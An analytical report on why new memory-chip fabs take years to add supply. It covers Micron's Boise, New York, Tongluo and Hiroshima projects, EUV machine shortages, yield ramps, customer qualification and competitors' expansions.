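Micron already had a working campus in Boise, with roads, utilities and staff. The federal review was also lighter. CHIPS Program Office (2024) published a draft environmental assessment for Boise in July 2024, eleven months before the New York draft. An assessment is shorter than an impact statement, and agencies use it when they don't expect serious effects or don't yet know whether there will be any. If an agency finds no serious effects, the review ends.

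The second Boise fab is a closer match for the first New York fab, because Micron started building both in 2026 and each will have about 600,000 square feet of cleanroom. Design work on the Boise fab began in the summer of 2025, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). Micron expects its first wafers in late 2028, little more than three years later. For the New York fab, it allows at least four years from groundbreaking, not counting design time.

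Permits account for only part of the difference. The New York site also needs new soil, a new substation, a new gas line and a new wastewater plant, and Micron has to assemble a workforce there from scratch, while it already had crews in Boise. The New York schedule may also be more cautious, so the actual gap could be smaller than the planned one.

### How long fabs take in other countries

VerWey used an industry database to compare about 635 greenfield fabs (entirely new ones rather than expansions) built between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days, or just under two years, to go from the start of construction to the start of production.

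| Region | Average days, 1990–2020 |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| Americas | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

Build times differed only modestly between regions over the whole period, but the American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. In the 2010s, China averaged 675 days and Taiwan 642. The number of new American fabs also fell from 55 to 22, so a few slow projects could have raised the American average considerably.

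VerWey suggests that permits are one reason for the slow American pace. His data can't show this directly because they measure time from the start of construction, which would exclude the first three years of the New York project. A rule that limits working hours or delays a power line could still slow a project after construction has begun, but so could a shortage of electricians.

The averages also mix memory fabs with other kinds, and small old fabs with large new ones. Size seems to make little difference. Fabs that could process at least 100,000 wafers a month took between 655 and 731 days on average, depending on the region, which is close to the average for all fabs. The United States built none of that size in those 30 years, so the comparison is weak evidence of how long a very large American fab should take.

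Exyte, a company that designs and builds fabs, has newer figures. It puts the total time at about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Exyte attributes the difference to slow American permits and to American crews not working around the clock. Its figures include design and permits, yet its time for Taiwan is shorter than VerWey's average for construction alone. The two sets therefore can't describe the same kind of project, and subtracting one from the other wouldn't show how long permits take. Both sets show that Taiwan builds much faster than the United States.

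Micron's New York schedule is slow even by American standards. The period from the groundbreaking to the start of 2030 is more than 1,400 days, about one and a half times the American average for the 2010s. The second Boise fab should take two to three years, in line with that average.

Even the fastest countries take more than a year and a half to build a fab. If Micron could build at the Japanese average, a fab it started in early 2026 would not produce anything until the second half of 2027. The section on the other memory makers covers how quickly Korean companies are building now.

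### What more money can shorten

On its June 2026 investor call, Micron named four limits on how fast the industry can add new fabs: long construction lead times worldwide, a shortage of workers in critical trades, complex regulation, including permits, and the need for more energy infrastructure (transcript, *$MU Micron Technology Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call*). Micron profits from high prices, so it has some reason to stress limits it can't control, but New York's history supports all four.

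Money helps most with construction. A company can pay for overtime, order steel and transformers early, and have contractors assemble sections of pipework off site while the shell goes up. But money can't remove every delay. Micron wanted crews in Clay to work from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. every day, and the town's rules didn't allow those hours, so the company had to ask for a change or an exemption. Concrete also needs time to harden, and only so many electricians can work in a cleanroom at once.

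A builder can solve its own labor shortage by paying more, but the workers often come from other building sites. The draft study estimates that each New York fab needs about 4,200 construction workers a day for roughly six months at its peak, and that about 2,000 may be available locally. The rest have to come from elsewhere while many other companies are building. The trade group SEMI expected work to start on 18 fabs worldwide in 2025, Semiconductor Digest reported, and data centers need many of the same electricians and pipefitters. The industry can't quickly train more of them, since an apprenticeship in these trades usually takes four or five years.

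Extra money speeds up permitting the least. A company can hire more consultants and offer to restore more wetlands, as Micron did, but it can't pay to shorten the public comment period. Political support probably helps more, and Micron had it from the county, the state and two presidents. Money helps somewhat more with power than with permits, since Micron can pay for a substation, but the utility still needs approval for the lines and time to build them.

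Micron has the money and motivation to build quickly, but when it sped up its first Boise fab's schedule in December 2025, it saved at most six months, or about a tenth of the time from announcement to first wafers. It moved the first wafers forward to mid-2027 and said it was also bringing forward equipment orders and speeding up installation across the company.

Micron spent over a third more in fiscal 2026 than it had planned that December, and memory prices gave it a strong reason to hurry, but in September 2026 it still expected the first wafers in mid-2027. Much of the extra money went to other sites and to machines, so this is only weak evidence of what a few billion dollars more would do in Boise. It does suggest that Micron had few ways left to save much time once the building's structure was up.

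With more money, a company can start more buildings at once, before anyone is sure of the demand for their chips. Micron is now spending most of the increase in its capital budget this way. A company can also buy a finished building from another company. The Tongluo fab came with 300,000 square feet of cleanroom, half as much as a new Boise fab, and it should be shipping in volume by the time the first Boise fab finishes its first wafers.

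## Why does a finished fab take longer still to deliver chips?

A finished fab is a clean, empty building. Before a company can sell chips made there, it has to install hundreds of machines, run wafers through them for about three months, raise the share of chips that work, and get customers to approve the chips. This usually takes a year or more, so the first Boise fab probably won't add much to the world's supply until 2028.

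Micron's purchase of the Tongluo fab in Taiwan gives a rough idea of how long these steps take, because the building already existed. Micron took it over from Powerchip Semiconductor, a Taiwanese chipmaker, in March 2026 and expected meaningful shipments from fiscal 2028, which begins in September 2027, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026). By June it had moved the date up by about a quarter, to mid-2027. Even on the faster schedule, about 15 months pass between taking over a working building and shipping in volume. Some of that time may go to clearing out Powerchip's production. A new fab wouldn't need that step, but its pipes and wiring are untested and its staff are often new.

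### Installing the machines

Crews move each machine into place and connect it to power, cooling water, gases, vacuum pumps and exhaust pipes. Engineers then run test wafers and adjust the machine until its results are right. They also have to match machines to one another, since two etchers of the same model can cut slightly different trenches.

A wafer goes through some kinds of machine dozens of times, so a fab that lacks one kind can't finish any wafers. But it can start before all its machines are installed. A company usually equips one small line, proves that the process works, and keeps adding machines while the first wafers are in progress. "First wafer output" is the date when this line finishes its first wafers, and most of the fab's floor may still be empty at that point.

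Micron has to pay for staff, power and test wafers throughout this period. According to Futurum's *Micron Q3 FY 2026*, the company expected start-up costs to become more noticeable from the summer of 2026 and to add $100 million to $200 million a quarter in fiscal 2027. These costs are small next to its capital spending, so they are unlikely to be why this stage is slow.

### The wait for EUV machines

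EUV machines are the hardest to get, because ASML is the only company that makes them. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, about a fourteenth of the wavelength used in older immersion machines, which still print most layers of a DRAM chip. The machine makes this light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to direct it through a vacuum with mirrors instead of lenses.

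For the finest layers, one EUV exposure can replace several exposures on an older machine, along with the coating and etching steps between them. This saves time and floor space. Micron said in March 2026 that the latest EUV machines would help it use its cleanrooms more efficiently.

An EUV machine is about the size of a bus. ASML assembles and tests it in the Netherlands, takes it apart, ships the pieces and puts them back together in the customer's fab, which normally takes months. When Micron installed its first EUV machine in Japan in the summer of 2025, it said the time from delivery to completed installation was the shortest for any EUV machine in the world, but it didn't say how many days that took. The building also needs a very stable floor with a lot of supporting equipment underneath. Micron is building a second cleanroom at Tongluo that can hold EUV machines.

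In July 2026, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 of its standard EUV machines that year, planned to raise that capacity by 30% for 2027, and was considering a further 30% increase for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* gives these plans as machine counts.

| Year | Standard EUV machines | Immersion machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 130 |
| 2027 | 85 | 170 |
| 2028, if ASML goes ahead | 110 | 220 |

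Morningstar found that customers had already booked virtually all of the added 2027 capacity and had begun making down payments. A chipmaker that ordered an EUV machine in the second half of 2026 without a reserved place would therefore probably wait about a year and a half, until 2028. Installing and adjusting the machine would take more time.

ASML found the extra capacity partly by helping its suppliers remove bottlenecks, turning research space over to production and testing machines less before shipment, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. ASML says that quality won't suffer and that customers are open to the change. But if some faults emerge only after delivery, customers will lose part of the time they gained.

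Memory makers also compete for these machines with processor makers. In an interview released with its July results, ASML (2026) said those customers were adding a lot of capacity on their existing advanced nodes and starting production on the next one as aggressively as they could. Large memory makers have responded by ordering early. SK Hynix placed an EUV order worth about $8 billion for delivery by the end of 2027, the largest that any company has disclosed, according to TechInsights' *SK Hynix's $8 Billion Bet* (2026). At a typical price of somewhat more than $200 million each, that would buy 30 to 40 machines, a fifth to a quarter of what ASML plans to build in 2026 and 2027 combined.

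### What Micron's agreement with ASML covers

Micron has its own multi-year agreement with ASML but did not disclose the price or number of machines on its June 2026 earnings call (*$MU Micron Technology Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call*). The agreement supports greater use of EUV on 1-delta, the DRAM node after 1-gamma, and on later nodes. Micron expected to begin volume production on its next DRAM node in the second half of 2027, as the first Boise fab starts up.

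Samsung and SK Hynix were using EUV for DRAM by 2021, but Micron waited until its 1-gamma node. It is therefore increasing its purchases from a low level while there are few machines to spare. The agreement makes it less likely that Micron will finish a building and then have to wait for EUV machines. It probably has little effect on when Boise produces its first wafers, because machines for a mid-2027 start have to arrive months earlier, and Micron would have had to order them well before June 2026.

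An EUV machine that handles 200 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time can print one layer on about 117,000 wafers a month (200 × 0.8 × 730 hours). A fab that makes 100,000 wafers a month would therefore need roughly one machine for each layer it prints with EUV. On a node with only a few such layers, that is a handful of machines among hundreds of others. If one of them arrives late, Micron may be unable to use part of the fab, even if everything else is ready.

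ASML's newest machines, called high-NA, print even finer details and can cost up to $400 million each. Samsung and the processor maker TSMC plan to adopt them over the next several years, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). Both companies and Intel have agreed on a technical change that could raise the machines' output by 40%. These changes will come too late to help a fab that opens in 2027.

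### A wafer spends about three months in the fab

Once the machines work, a DRAM wafer still takes about three months to process, depending on the node and how full the fab is. A modern DRAM chip requires many hundreds of steps, most of them in a fixed order because each layer sits on the one below. Wafers spend much of that time waiting, since machines process them in batches and the busiest machines always have a queue.

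To finish its first wafers in July 2027, Micron would have to start them around April, so it would need a complete working line by then. Likewise, wafers started after September 2028 won't be finished until 2029, so any machine Micron installs in the last quarter of 2028 can raise that year's output only if it relieves a bottleneck for wafers that are already partly finished.

A fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month and takes three months to finish each one holds about 300,000 unfinished wafers at any time. Micron has to fill this pipeline before the fab can deliver at its full rate.

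Finished wafers then go to another site for testing, cutting and packaging, which typically adds several weeks for ordinary DRAM.

### Raising the yield

Early wafers from a new fab contain fewer working chips than later wafers do. A particle, a slightly misaligned layer or a trench that is too shallow can ruin a memory cell. DRAM makers include spare rows and columns of cells on every chip to replace faulty ones, but they have to scrap a chip with too many faults.

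Engineers raise the yield by finding the most common cause of failure, changing the process and checking whether the change worked. If they have to wait for finished wafers, each attempt takes about three months, which allows only four rounds a year. They save time by measuring wafers partway through and running experiments on only a few steps, but some faults appear only when the chip is complete. Companies ramp up slowly in large part because a fab that filled every machine on the first day could make three months of bad wafers before anyone noticed.

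Micron said in September 2025 that its 1-gamma node had reached mature yields in record time, 50% faster than the previous node. It doesn't publish its yields, so outsiders can't tell what yield it counts as mature. The record also came from established fabs with experienced staff, so a new fab would probably take longer.

How quickly the yield rises in Boise will depend on what Micron makes there first. If it starts with 1-gamma, it can copy a process that it will have run in Taiwan for about two years by mid-2027. If it starts with 1-delta, its engineers will be learning a new node and a new fab at the same time, although the people who developed the node will be on the same campus.

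### Getting customers to approve the chips

Large customers don't buy memory in volume until they have tested it. In this process, called qualification, they check that the chip works with their processors and circuit boards across a range of temperatures and voltages, and that it keeps working. One common reliability test runs chips hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and more equipment doesn't shorten it. If the chips fail, the maker has to correct the fault and often send new samples, which can mean waiting for another set of wafers.

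A chip that has passed testing may need some of it repeated when the maker moves production to another fab. The design is the same, but different machines may produce slightly different transistors, and a cloud company that plans to install millions of these chips wants to know about any differences before it buys them. Such a move usually requires less testing than a new chip does.

The first customer approval of a new chip can take about half a year. Micron sent customers samples of its first 1-gamma chips in February 2025. A PC maker gave the first approval, for a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, in the quarter that ended in late August, and Micron began volume shipments that same quarter. Other customers followed later.

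In a shortage, customers have good reason to speed up their tests. A PC maker that can't get enough memory may move a new supplier's chips to the front of its testing queue. Customers with strategic agreements have promised to buy set volumes, so they also have an interest in getting the new fab approved. Faster testing could save weeks, but cloud companies and makers of AI processors are unlikely to skip reliability tests on parts that could bring down very expensive machines.

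### HBM needs more steps after the wafer

HBM takes longer than ordinary DRAM to reach customers. By industry estimates, it takes one and a half to two months longer to produce than DDR5, and more than half a year in total to go from blank wafer to finished stack.

The first addition is the vertical wiring. Machines etch thousands of narrow, deep holes into each chip, line them with an insulator and fill them with copper. These holes take a long time to etch and are hard to fill without gaps, which can break connections. The maker then grinds the wafer thinner than a human hair to expose the copper at the back. A wafer that thin bends and cracks easily, so machines must glue it to a support before handling it.

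The next step is stacking. Micron's 12-high HBM4 stack has 12 DRAM chips on top of a base chip that connects them to the processor. The maker tests the DRAM chips before stacking, since one bad chip can spoil the other 11. It then lines up thousands of tiny contacts on each layer and bonds them with heat and pressure. Each added layer takes more machine time and adds another chance of a defect.

Small losses compound with each layer. If 99% of layers are added without a fault, about 89% of 12-high stacks will work (0.99 to the 12th power), and at 98% the share falls to 78%. Micron has also sent customers samples of a 16-high stack, and about 85% of those would work at 99% a layer. These percentages are illustrative because memory makers keep the real ones secret, but they show why HBM yields take longer to mature than the yields of the chips inside.

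The finished stack then has to pass its own tests at full speed and under heat. Next it goes to the company that mounts it beside the AI processor, and the customer tests the whole package. A stack can meet its specification and still run too hot next to a particular processor. The specification can also change. Micron said in September 2025 that the speed requirements for HBM4 had risen during development. It had recently sent samples of a faster version, and began volume shipments in the first quarter of 2026, perhaps half a year after the samples. Those chips came from existing fabs and used an older, proven node.

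Each new generation of memory can make Micron dependent on another supplier. Micron makes the base chip for HBM4 itself, but TSMC will make it for HBM4E, the version Micron plans to produce in volume in 2027. A delay at TSMC could hold up HBM4E even if Micron has plenty of DRAM wafers.

Micron is also getting better at these steps. In June 2026 it said that it was increasing production of 12-high HBM4 twice as fast as it had for the previous generation, and that it expected to reach mature yields significantly sooner. Its Singapore packaging plant should be running before the first Boise wafers arrive. Those wafers would have to go to Asia for stacking, but air freight takes days, so shipping adds much less time than stacking and testing.

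### Why Micron expects little from Boise before 2028

Christopher Moore, a Micron vice president who runs marketing for its phone and PC business, told the reporter Zuhair in *Micron Exclusive* that the company had broken ground in Boise three years earlier and had moved the fab's start from the end of 2027 to the middle of that year. But he said buyers wouldn't see "real output, meaningful output" until 2028, because Micron first had to get the machines running and win customers' approval.

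The earlier start also brings forward every later step. Without it, the same delays would have pushed meaningful output from Boise well into the second half of 2028.

Press coverage turned Moore's remark into a broader forecast. The title of TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly Sees Memory Crunch Through 2028* (2026) suggests the shortage will last until the end of 2028. In the passage about Boise, Moore was talking about when one fab would deliver, not when the whole market will have enough memory. Zuhair also wrote that memory makers keep having to change their schedules by several quarters, but this appears to be the reporter's view rather than Moore's.

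Moore works in marketing, and Micron benefits when buyers expect a long shortage and sign long contracts. But the engineering is enough to explain the delay, and Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, later gave the same timing. He told the television host Jim Cramer that production in Boise would ramp up mainly in 2028, the Miami Herald reported in July 2026.

TechInsights estimates in *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High* that a new fab takes three to five years from groundbreaking to meaningful output, and longer when permits or machines are late. By Moore's account, Micron broke ground around the start of 2023, so meaningful output in 2028 would come at least five years later.

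### An illustration: a fab of 100,000 wafers a month

**This example is hypothetical. It is not a forecast for Boise.** It assumes a fab that:

- can process 100,000 wafers a month, VerWey's threshold for very large fabs
- finishes its first wafers at the start of July 2027, in line with Micron's date for Boise
- then raises its output by the same amount every month for 18 months, which fits Mehrotra's description of a ramp mainly in 2028

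Press reports about OpenAI's plans equated 900,000 wafers a month with about 40% of world DRAM output. That implies a world total of about 2.25 million wafers a month (900,000 ÷ 0.4), or 27 million a year, as of late 2025. If those reports are accurate, the new fab would add 4.4% to that total at full output.

Six months into the ramp, at the end of 2027, the fab would be running at a third of its capacity, or about 33,000 wafers a month. Because it started from zero, it would have averaged half that rate and finished about 100,000 wafers, or 0.4% of a year's world output. During 2028 it would finish another 800,000 wafers, or 3% of world output, and reach full capacity at the end of the year.

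| Length of ramp | Wafers finished in 2027 | Monthly rate at end of 2027 | Wafers finished in 2028 | Monthly rate at end of 2028 | 2028 output as share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 150,000 | 50,000 | 1,050,000 | 100,000 | 3.9% |
| 18 months | 100,000 | 33,000 | 800,000 | 100,000 | 3.0% |
| 24 months | 75,000 | 25,000 | 600,000 | 75,000 | 2.2% |

The length of the ramp matters a great deal to the fab's owner, since the fastest ramp produces 75% more wafers in 2028 than the slowest. But it makes little difference to world supply in 2027, because even with a 12-month ramp, the fab would finish less than 0.6% of a year's world output before 2028.

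These figures count finished wafers, and buyers would get the chips later. Suppose customers approve the fab at the end of December 2027, and testing and packaging take a month. The fab sells nothing in 2027. If it stored the chips it made while waiting for approval, it can sell them in 2028, and its sales that year still come to about 800,000 wafers' worth. A cautious company would make fewer wafers before approval, and its output would look more like the 24-month case.

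The table also counts every wafer equally. This overstates supply in the first months, because early wafers contain fewer working chips. Once yields mature, however, the fab's share of the world's bits would be higher than its share of wafers, because a wafer made on a new node holds more bits than the world's average wafer.

The market is also growing quickly. In June 2026, Micron expected the industry to ship 20 to 25% more DRAM bits that year than in 2025. At that pace, the extra 3% from a very large new fab in 2028 would equal less than two months of growth.

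## Can existing factories raise output sooner?

Existing factories can raise output sooner, and they supplied almost all of Micron's growth in DRAM output in 2026. Memory makers can produce more chips without building a new factory by moving to a newer process node, speeding up their machines, converting NAND floor space to DRAM, or buying a finished building from another company. These methods take months or, at most, a year or two. Most of them also need cleanroom space, which is their main limit.

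### How a new node adds bits

To move a production line to a newer node, engineers replace some machines, add others and adjust the rest. The line makes fewer chips during the change, and more of the first chips on the new node are faulty. After that, the same building produces more memory, because each wafer holds more bits.

Micron's 1-gamma node shows how quickly this can happen. Volume shipments began in the summer of 2025. That December, Micron expected 1-gamma to account for more than half of its DRAM bits in the second half of 2026. By the end of September 2026, it was the company's largest-volume DRAM node, according to 鲍奕龙's account of the September investor call. Micron may not have reached its target, because the largest of several nodes can still make up less than half of the total. In the latest quarter, 1-gamma products brought in nearly half the revenue of Micron's phone and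 PC division, which the company took as a sign that customers were approving new chips faster.

Micron can't move every line to the newest node as long as customers want its HBM4, which uses the previous node, 1-beta, according to Micron's June 2026 results.

Micron's next DRAM and NAND nodes should enter volume production in the second half of 2027. The 1-gamma DRAM node took about a year to go from its first volume shipments to being Micron's largest node. At that pace, the next DRAM node would become the largest in the second half of 2028 and add little output in 2027.

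### Why each new node adds less

Micron told investors in June 2026 that node transitions were "driving slower bit growth over time" and that it therefore needed much more cleanroom space (*$MU Micron Technology Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call*). Its finance chief, Mark Murphy, told analysts the same day that the falling gains from new nodes were one of the industry's supply problems (*Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Post-Earnings Call*).

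Part of the reason is that the capacitor in each DRAM cell has to hold enough charge to distinguish a 1 from a 0, however small the cell is. Engineers have kept the charge up by making capacitors taller and narrower, but these are harder to etch and more likely to lean and touch their neighbors. The circuits that read the cells also don't shrink as easily as the cells do. NAND makers instead add bits mainly by stacking more layers of cells, but each extra layer takes time to deposit and deepens the holes through the stack.

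If the cleanroom is full, the extra processing steps also reduce the number of wafers the fab can make, which cancels part of the gain. The table shows a hypothetical fab that makes 100,000 wafers a month and moves to a node that needs 10% more machine time per wafer.

| Case | Gain in bits per wafer | Wafers per month after the move | Gain in total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger gain, full cleanroom | 30% | 90,900 | 18% |
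| Smaller gain, full cleanroom | 20% | 90,900 | 9% |
| Smaller gain, room for more machines | 20% | 100,000 | 20% |

In this hypothetical example, when the gain per wafer falls by a third, from 30% to 20%, the gain for the whole fab falls by half. Extra floor space more than doubles the fab's gain from the weaker node, which is why a company might build a cleanroom just to keep its number of wafers steady.

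The first phase of Micron's expansion at its Hiroshima facility will add about 300,000 square feet of cleanroom, and machines will start moving in during the second half of 2028, according to Evertiq's *Micron breaks ground on new cleanroom at Hiroshima facility* (2026).

The new NAND fab in Singapore has a similar purpose, according to *Why Micron's Singapore NAND Expansion Marks a New Phase of Capacity Planning* (2026) by TechInsights, a chip research firm. The firm had already assumed in its supply forecasts that Micron would need the building to maintain its wafer output as NAND processing became slower and more complex. Micron presents the fab as a response to growing demand. It plans to spend about $24 billion on it over ten years and eventually have 700,000 square feet of cleanroom there. Both explanations can be true, because the first machines can make up for lost wafers and Micron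 can add more later if the market justifies them.

Micron benefits when investors expect scarcity, but other evidence supports its claim that new nodes no longer deliver large output gains from the same floor space. TechInsights independently reached the same view of NAND, and Micron is paying for buildings that would make less sense if the claim were wrong.

### Upgrades and faster installation

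A fab can also process more wafers by fitting its machines with faster parts, replacing them with newer models that handle more wafers an hour in the same space, or shortening the time they sit idle for repairs. These changes help only at a bottleneck. If a fab's etchers can process 100,000 wafers a month and everything else can handle 105,000, faster etchers raise output by at most 5% before another kind of machine becomes the bottleneck.

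By June 2026 Micron was working with its suppliers on replacements, upgrades and faster installation. It was also using AI to find the causes of manufacturing faults, in some cases in half the time it took before. Engineers raise the yield one fault at a time, so finding causes sooner could matter as much as a faster machine.

Micron doesn't publish how many extra bits these changes produced. The best clue is its forecast for industry-wide DRAM shipments in 2026, which rose from about 20% growth in December to the mid-20s in September. Growth of 25% instead of 20% would mean about 4% more memory than Micron expected in December (1.25 ÷ 1.20). A new fab can't explain that increase within nine months unless it was already nearly finished. Faster installation, better yields and upgrades probably explain much of it, but other makers' newly finished cleanrooms may also have contributed.

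### Turning NAND floor space over to DRAM

DRAM and NAND fabs use the same wafer size and need similar cleanrooms, power and water, so a company that makes both can replace NAND machines with DRAM machines. Some equipment can serve either product, but NAND relies more on depositing and etching tall stacks, while DRAM needs more of the finest lithography. Converting a fab saves construction time, but the company still has to wait for machines, tune the process and get customers to approve the chips.

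Micron said in June that NAND suppliers were doing this, and that the practice was holding back growth in NAND supply. Micron itself doesn't appear to be planning a large shift. One of its executives told analysts that DRAM usually brings in 75 to 80% of revenue and NAND the rest, and that the company was comfortable with that mix. The next section covers Samsung's conversions.

Conversion has helped raise NAND prices. In the quarter that ended in late May, Micron's average NAND price rose by around 85%, compared with a little over 60% for DRAM. Growing demand for NAND also contributed. Micron's sales of data center SSDs reached nearly $10 billion in the following quarter, more than ten times as much as a year earlier. AI data centers use these drives partly to store the intermediate results of long conversations, so that processors don't have to calculate them again.

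Conversion therefore takes memory from one group of AI customers to supply another, and phone and PC makers, which need both kinds, get more of one and less of the other. Conversion also becomes less attractive as NAND prices rise. A company loses little by cutting NAND output when NAND is cheap, but by mid-2026 Micron was earning record margins on both products.

NAND space lost to DRAM will also take time to replace. Micron's new Singapore fab won't produce its first wafers until the second half of 2028, and Micron expects NAND to remain scarce through that year.

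### Buying the Tongluo fab

Micron's largest shortcut to more output is an existing Powerchip fab in Tongluo, in western Taiwan. In January 2026, Micron announced that it had signed a letter of intent to buy the fab for $1.8 billion in cash (Micron, 2026). The fab has 300,000 square feet of cleanroom for 300-millimeter wafers and is close to Micron's existing DRAM site in Taichung.

Powerchip had opened the fab less than two years earlier. The company said it had invested more than NT$300 billion (about $9.5 billion) in the fab and could make 50,000 wafers a month there, according to Briefly's *Micron to boost DRAM output with $1.8bn chip fab buy*. The sum presumably includes machines for older kinds of processor and control chips, which are of limited use to Micron.

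Even so, $1.8 billion looks like a good price for the building. Each Boise fab should cost about $25 billion, and VerWey estimates that the shell accounts for 20 to 40% of a fab's cost, or $5 billion to $10 billion in Boise. At that rate, a building with half the cleanroom space, like Powerchip's, would cost $2.5 billion to $5 billion. As part of the deal, Micron will also pay Powerchip for work on DRAM packaging and help it improve its own specialty DRAM at another site, according to DQIndia's *PSMC signs LoI with Micron to sell its P5 fabrication site*.

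Micron could easily afford it, since its operations brought in $1.8 billion about every four days in the summer of 2026. Suitable buildings are much harder to find than money. A memory maker needs a large, modern cleanroom that is near experienced staff and whose owner is willing to sell. Powerchip had a reason to sell because it wanted to drop low-margin products and make more chips for AI.

The purchase moves cleanroom space from one part of the chip industry to another. Powerchip has said it can relocate production without disrupting its customers, but the industry now has less room for the older chips Powerchip made in Tongluo.

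The site will make a useful but modest addition to DRAM supply. Matching Powerchip's 50,000 wafers a month would give Micron about 2% of the roughly 2.25 million DRAM wafers a month implied by press reports on OpenAI's plans. Micron may produce fewer, because modern DRAM wafers usually need more processing than the wafers Powerchip made there.

EUV could be another limit. The first cleanroom at Tongluo may not be able to hold EUV machines, because Powerchip built it for chips that don't need them. If it can't, Micron could make DRAM on older nodes there or send wafers to Taichung for the EUV steps. The second cleanroom, which will be about the same size, can hold EUV machines.

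### How much time an existing building saves

Manufacturing Dive reported that work to convert the Tongluo cleanroom was due to begin in March 2026. In September, Micron still expected meaningful shipments in mid-2027. The table compares Tongluo with two projects where Micron has to construct the building first.

| Project | Cleanroom, square feet | Start | First wafers | Meaningful output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
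| Tongluo, existing building | 300,000 | Takeover, March 2026 | No date given | Mid-2027 |
| Hiroshima expansion | 300,000 | Groundbreaking, summer 2026 | Late 2028 | Probably 2029 |
| First Boise fab | 600,000 | Groundbreaking, September 2022 | Mid-2027 | 2028 |

Tongluo should take about 15 months to reach meaningful output, while Boise will take more than five years. Tongluo's existing building explains only part of the difference. The Boise fab is also twice as large, American construction is slow, and Micron started the project during a slump, when it had little reason to hurry.

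Hiroshima is a fairer comparison for Tongluo because it has the same cleanroom area, is on an existing Asian campus, and was also started in 2026, when prices were at record levels. Its date for meaningful output is an estimate based on Micron's remark that new fabs take several quarters after their first wafers to contribute much. If that means mid-2029, Hiroshima will take about three years, and the finished building at Tongluo saves Micron somewhat less than two years. All these dates are forecasts, and Tongluo could be delayed.

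Adding a cleanroom to an existing site can also be delayed. Micron stopped work on a new one at its site in Taoyuan, Taiwan, in mid-October, according to supply chain sources cited in *Micron has paused a Taiwan cleanroom since October amid labor dispute* (Han, 2026). The company was in a dispute with the local union over profit sharing, and in early November no restart date had been set. Micron said its operations in Taiwan were normal but didn't comment on the construction, according to *Micron Says Taiwan Operations Normal as Taoyuan Union Talks End Without Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026). The timing suggests that the dispute caused the pause, but neither report establishes that it did.

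### How much supply grew in 2026

Micron raised its forecasts for the industry's growth in bit shipments during the year.

| Date of forecast | DRAM growth in 2026 | NAND growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About 20% | About 20% |
| June 2026 | Low to mid-20s | About 20% |
| September 2026 | Mid-20s | Low 20s |

Micron's growth is a better guide to what existing factories can do than the industry's figures, which include new fabs that other companies opened. Micron expected its DRAM supply to grow about as fast as the industry's, and it opened no new DRAM fab in 2026 apart from the expansion in Manassas, which didn't start its first wafers until mid-year.

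If Micron's share of the world's DRAM bits is about a fifth, like its share of DRAM revenue, 25% growth in its bit output would add about 5% to world supply. The hypothetical fab in the previous section, with 100,000 wafers a month, added 3% in its first full year. Micron therefore gained more output from its existing factories in 2026 than it could expect from a very large new one in 2028.

Little of this growth can have come from selling existing inventory, because Micron held enough for 126 days at the end of November 2025 and still had enough for 120 days at the end of May 2026.

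The headline annual rate makes recent growth look faster than it was. It compares the average for 2026 with the average for 2025, so it includes increases during 2025. In the quarter to late May 2026, Micron's DRAM shipments were only a few percent higher than in the quarter before. Growth of 3% a quarter comes to about 13% a year, roughly half the headline rate.

Micron expects industry NAND shipments to grow by around 25% in both 2027 and 2028. Its own DRAM growth in 2027 will have to come mostly from moving its remaining lines to 1-gamma, further improvements to existing machines and, from the middle of the year, production at Tongluo.

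## What capacity are the other memory makers adding?

SK Hynix and Samsung are together adding more DRAM capacity than Micron, but much of it is in buildings that won't produce many chips before late 2028. By the end of 2027, they could be processing about 185,000 more DRAM wafers a month than at the start of 2026, adding about 8% to world capacity. Most of that increase would come from a fab SK Hynix has nearly finished equipping and from NAND lines Samsung has been converting to DRAM. The Chinese maker CXMT is also expanding, but it can't buy the most advanced machines.

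The Korean companies announce their plans in trillions of won. In 2026, a trillion won was worth roughly $650 million to $750 million, depending on the month.

### SK Hynix's first Yongin fab

In February 2026, SK Hynix announced that it would spend another 21.6 trillion won ($15 billion) on its first fab in Yongin, near Seoul, bringing the construction budget to about 31 trillion won. The new money pays for the rest of the shell and five more cleanrooms, for a total of six by the end of 2030, but not for machines. Asia Business Daily's *Step-by-Step Roadmap for SK hynix's Yongin Fab* puts the cost of finishing and equipping the fab at about 160 trillion won. The construction budget is therefore between a sixth and a fifth of the total cost, depending on how much of it the 160 trillion already includes.

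SK Hynix also moved the opening of the first cleanroom from May to February 2027. The cleanroom will still be empty then, although some reports treated February as the fab's start date. SK Hynix plans to deliver the first production wafers in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다* (이, 2026), a report in a Korean trade newspaper. In early November, the first stage of the building was 85.58% complete. Its frame was up, its wastewater plant was almost ready, and crews were working on the interior, pipes and wiring.

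SK hynix's first equipment order for its Yongin Y1 fab covers only about 20,000 wafers a month, according to a Korean press report relayed in TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Starts Yongin Y1 Equipment Orders* (2026). Supplier sources cited in TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly to Double DRAM Capacity to 1M Monthly Wafers* (2026) expect the whole fab to reach 360,000 wafers a month by the first half of 2030. That averages 60,000 for each of its six cleanrooms, so the first order would fill about a third of the first one.

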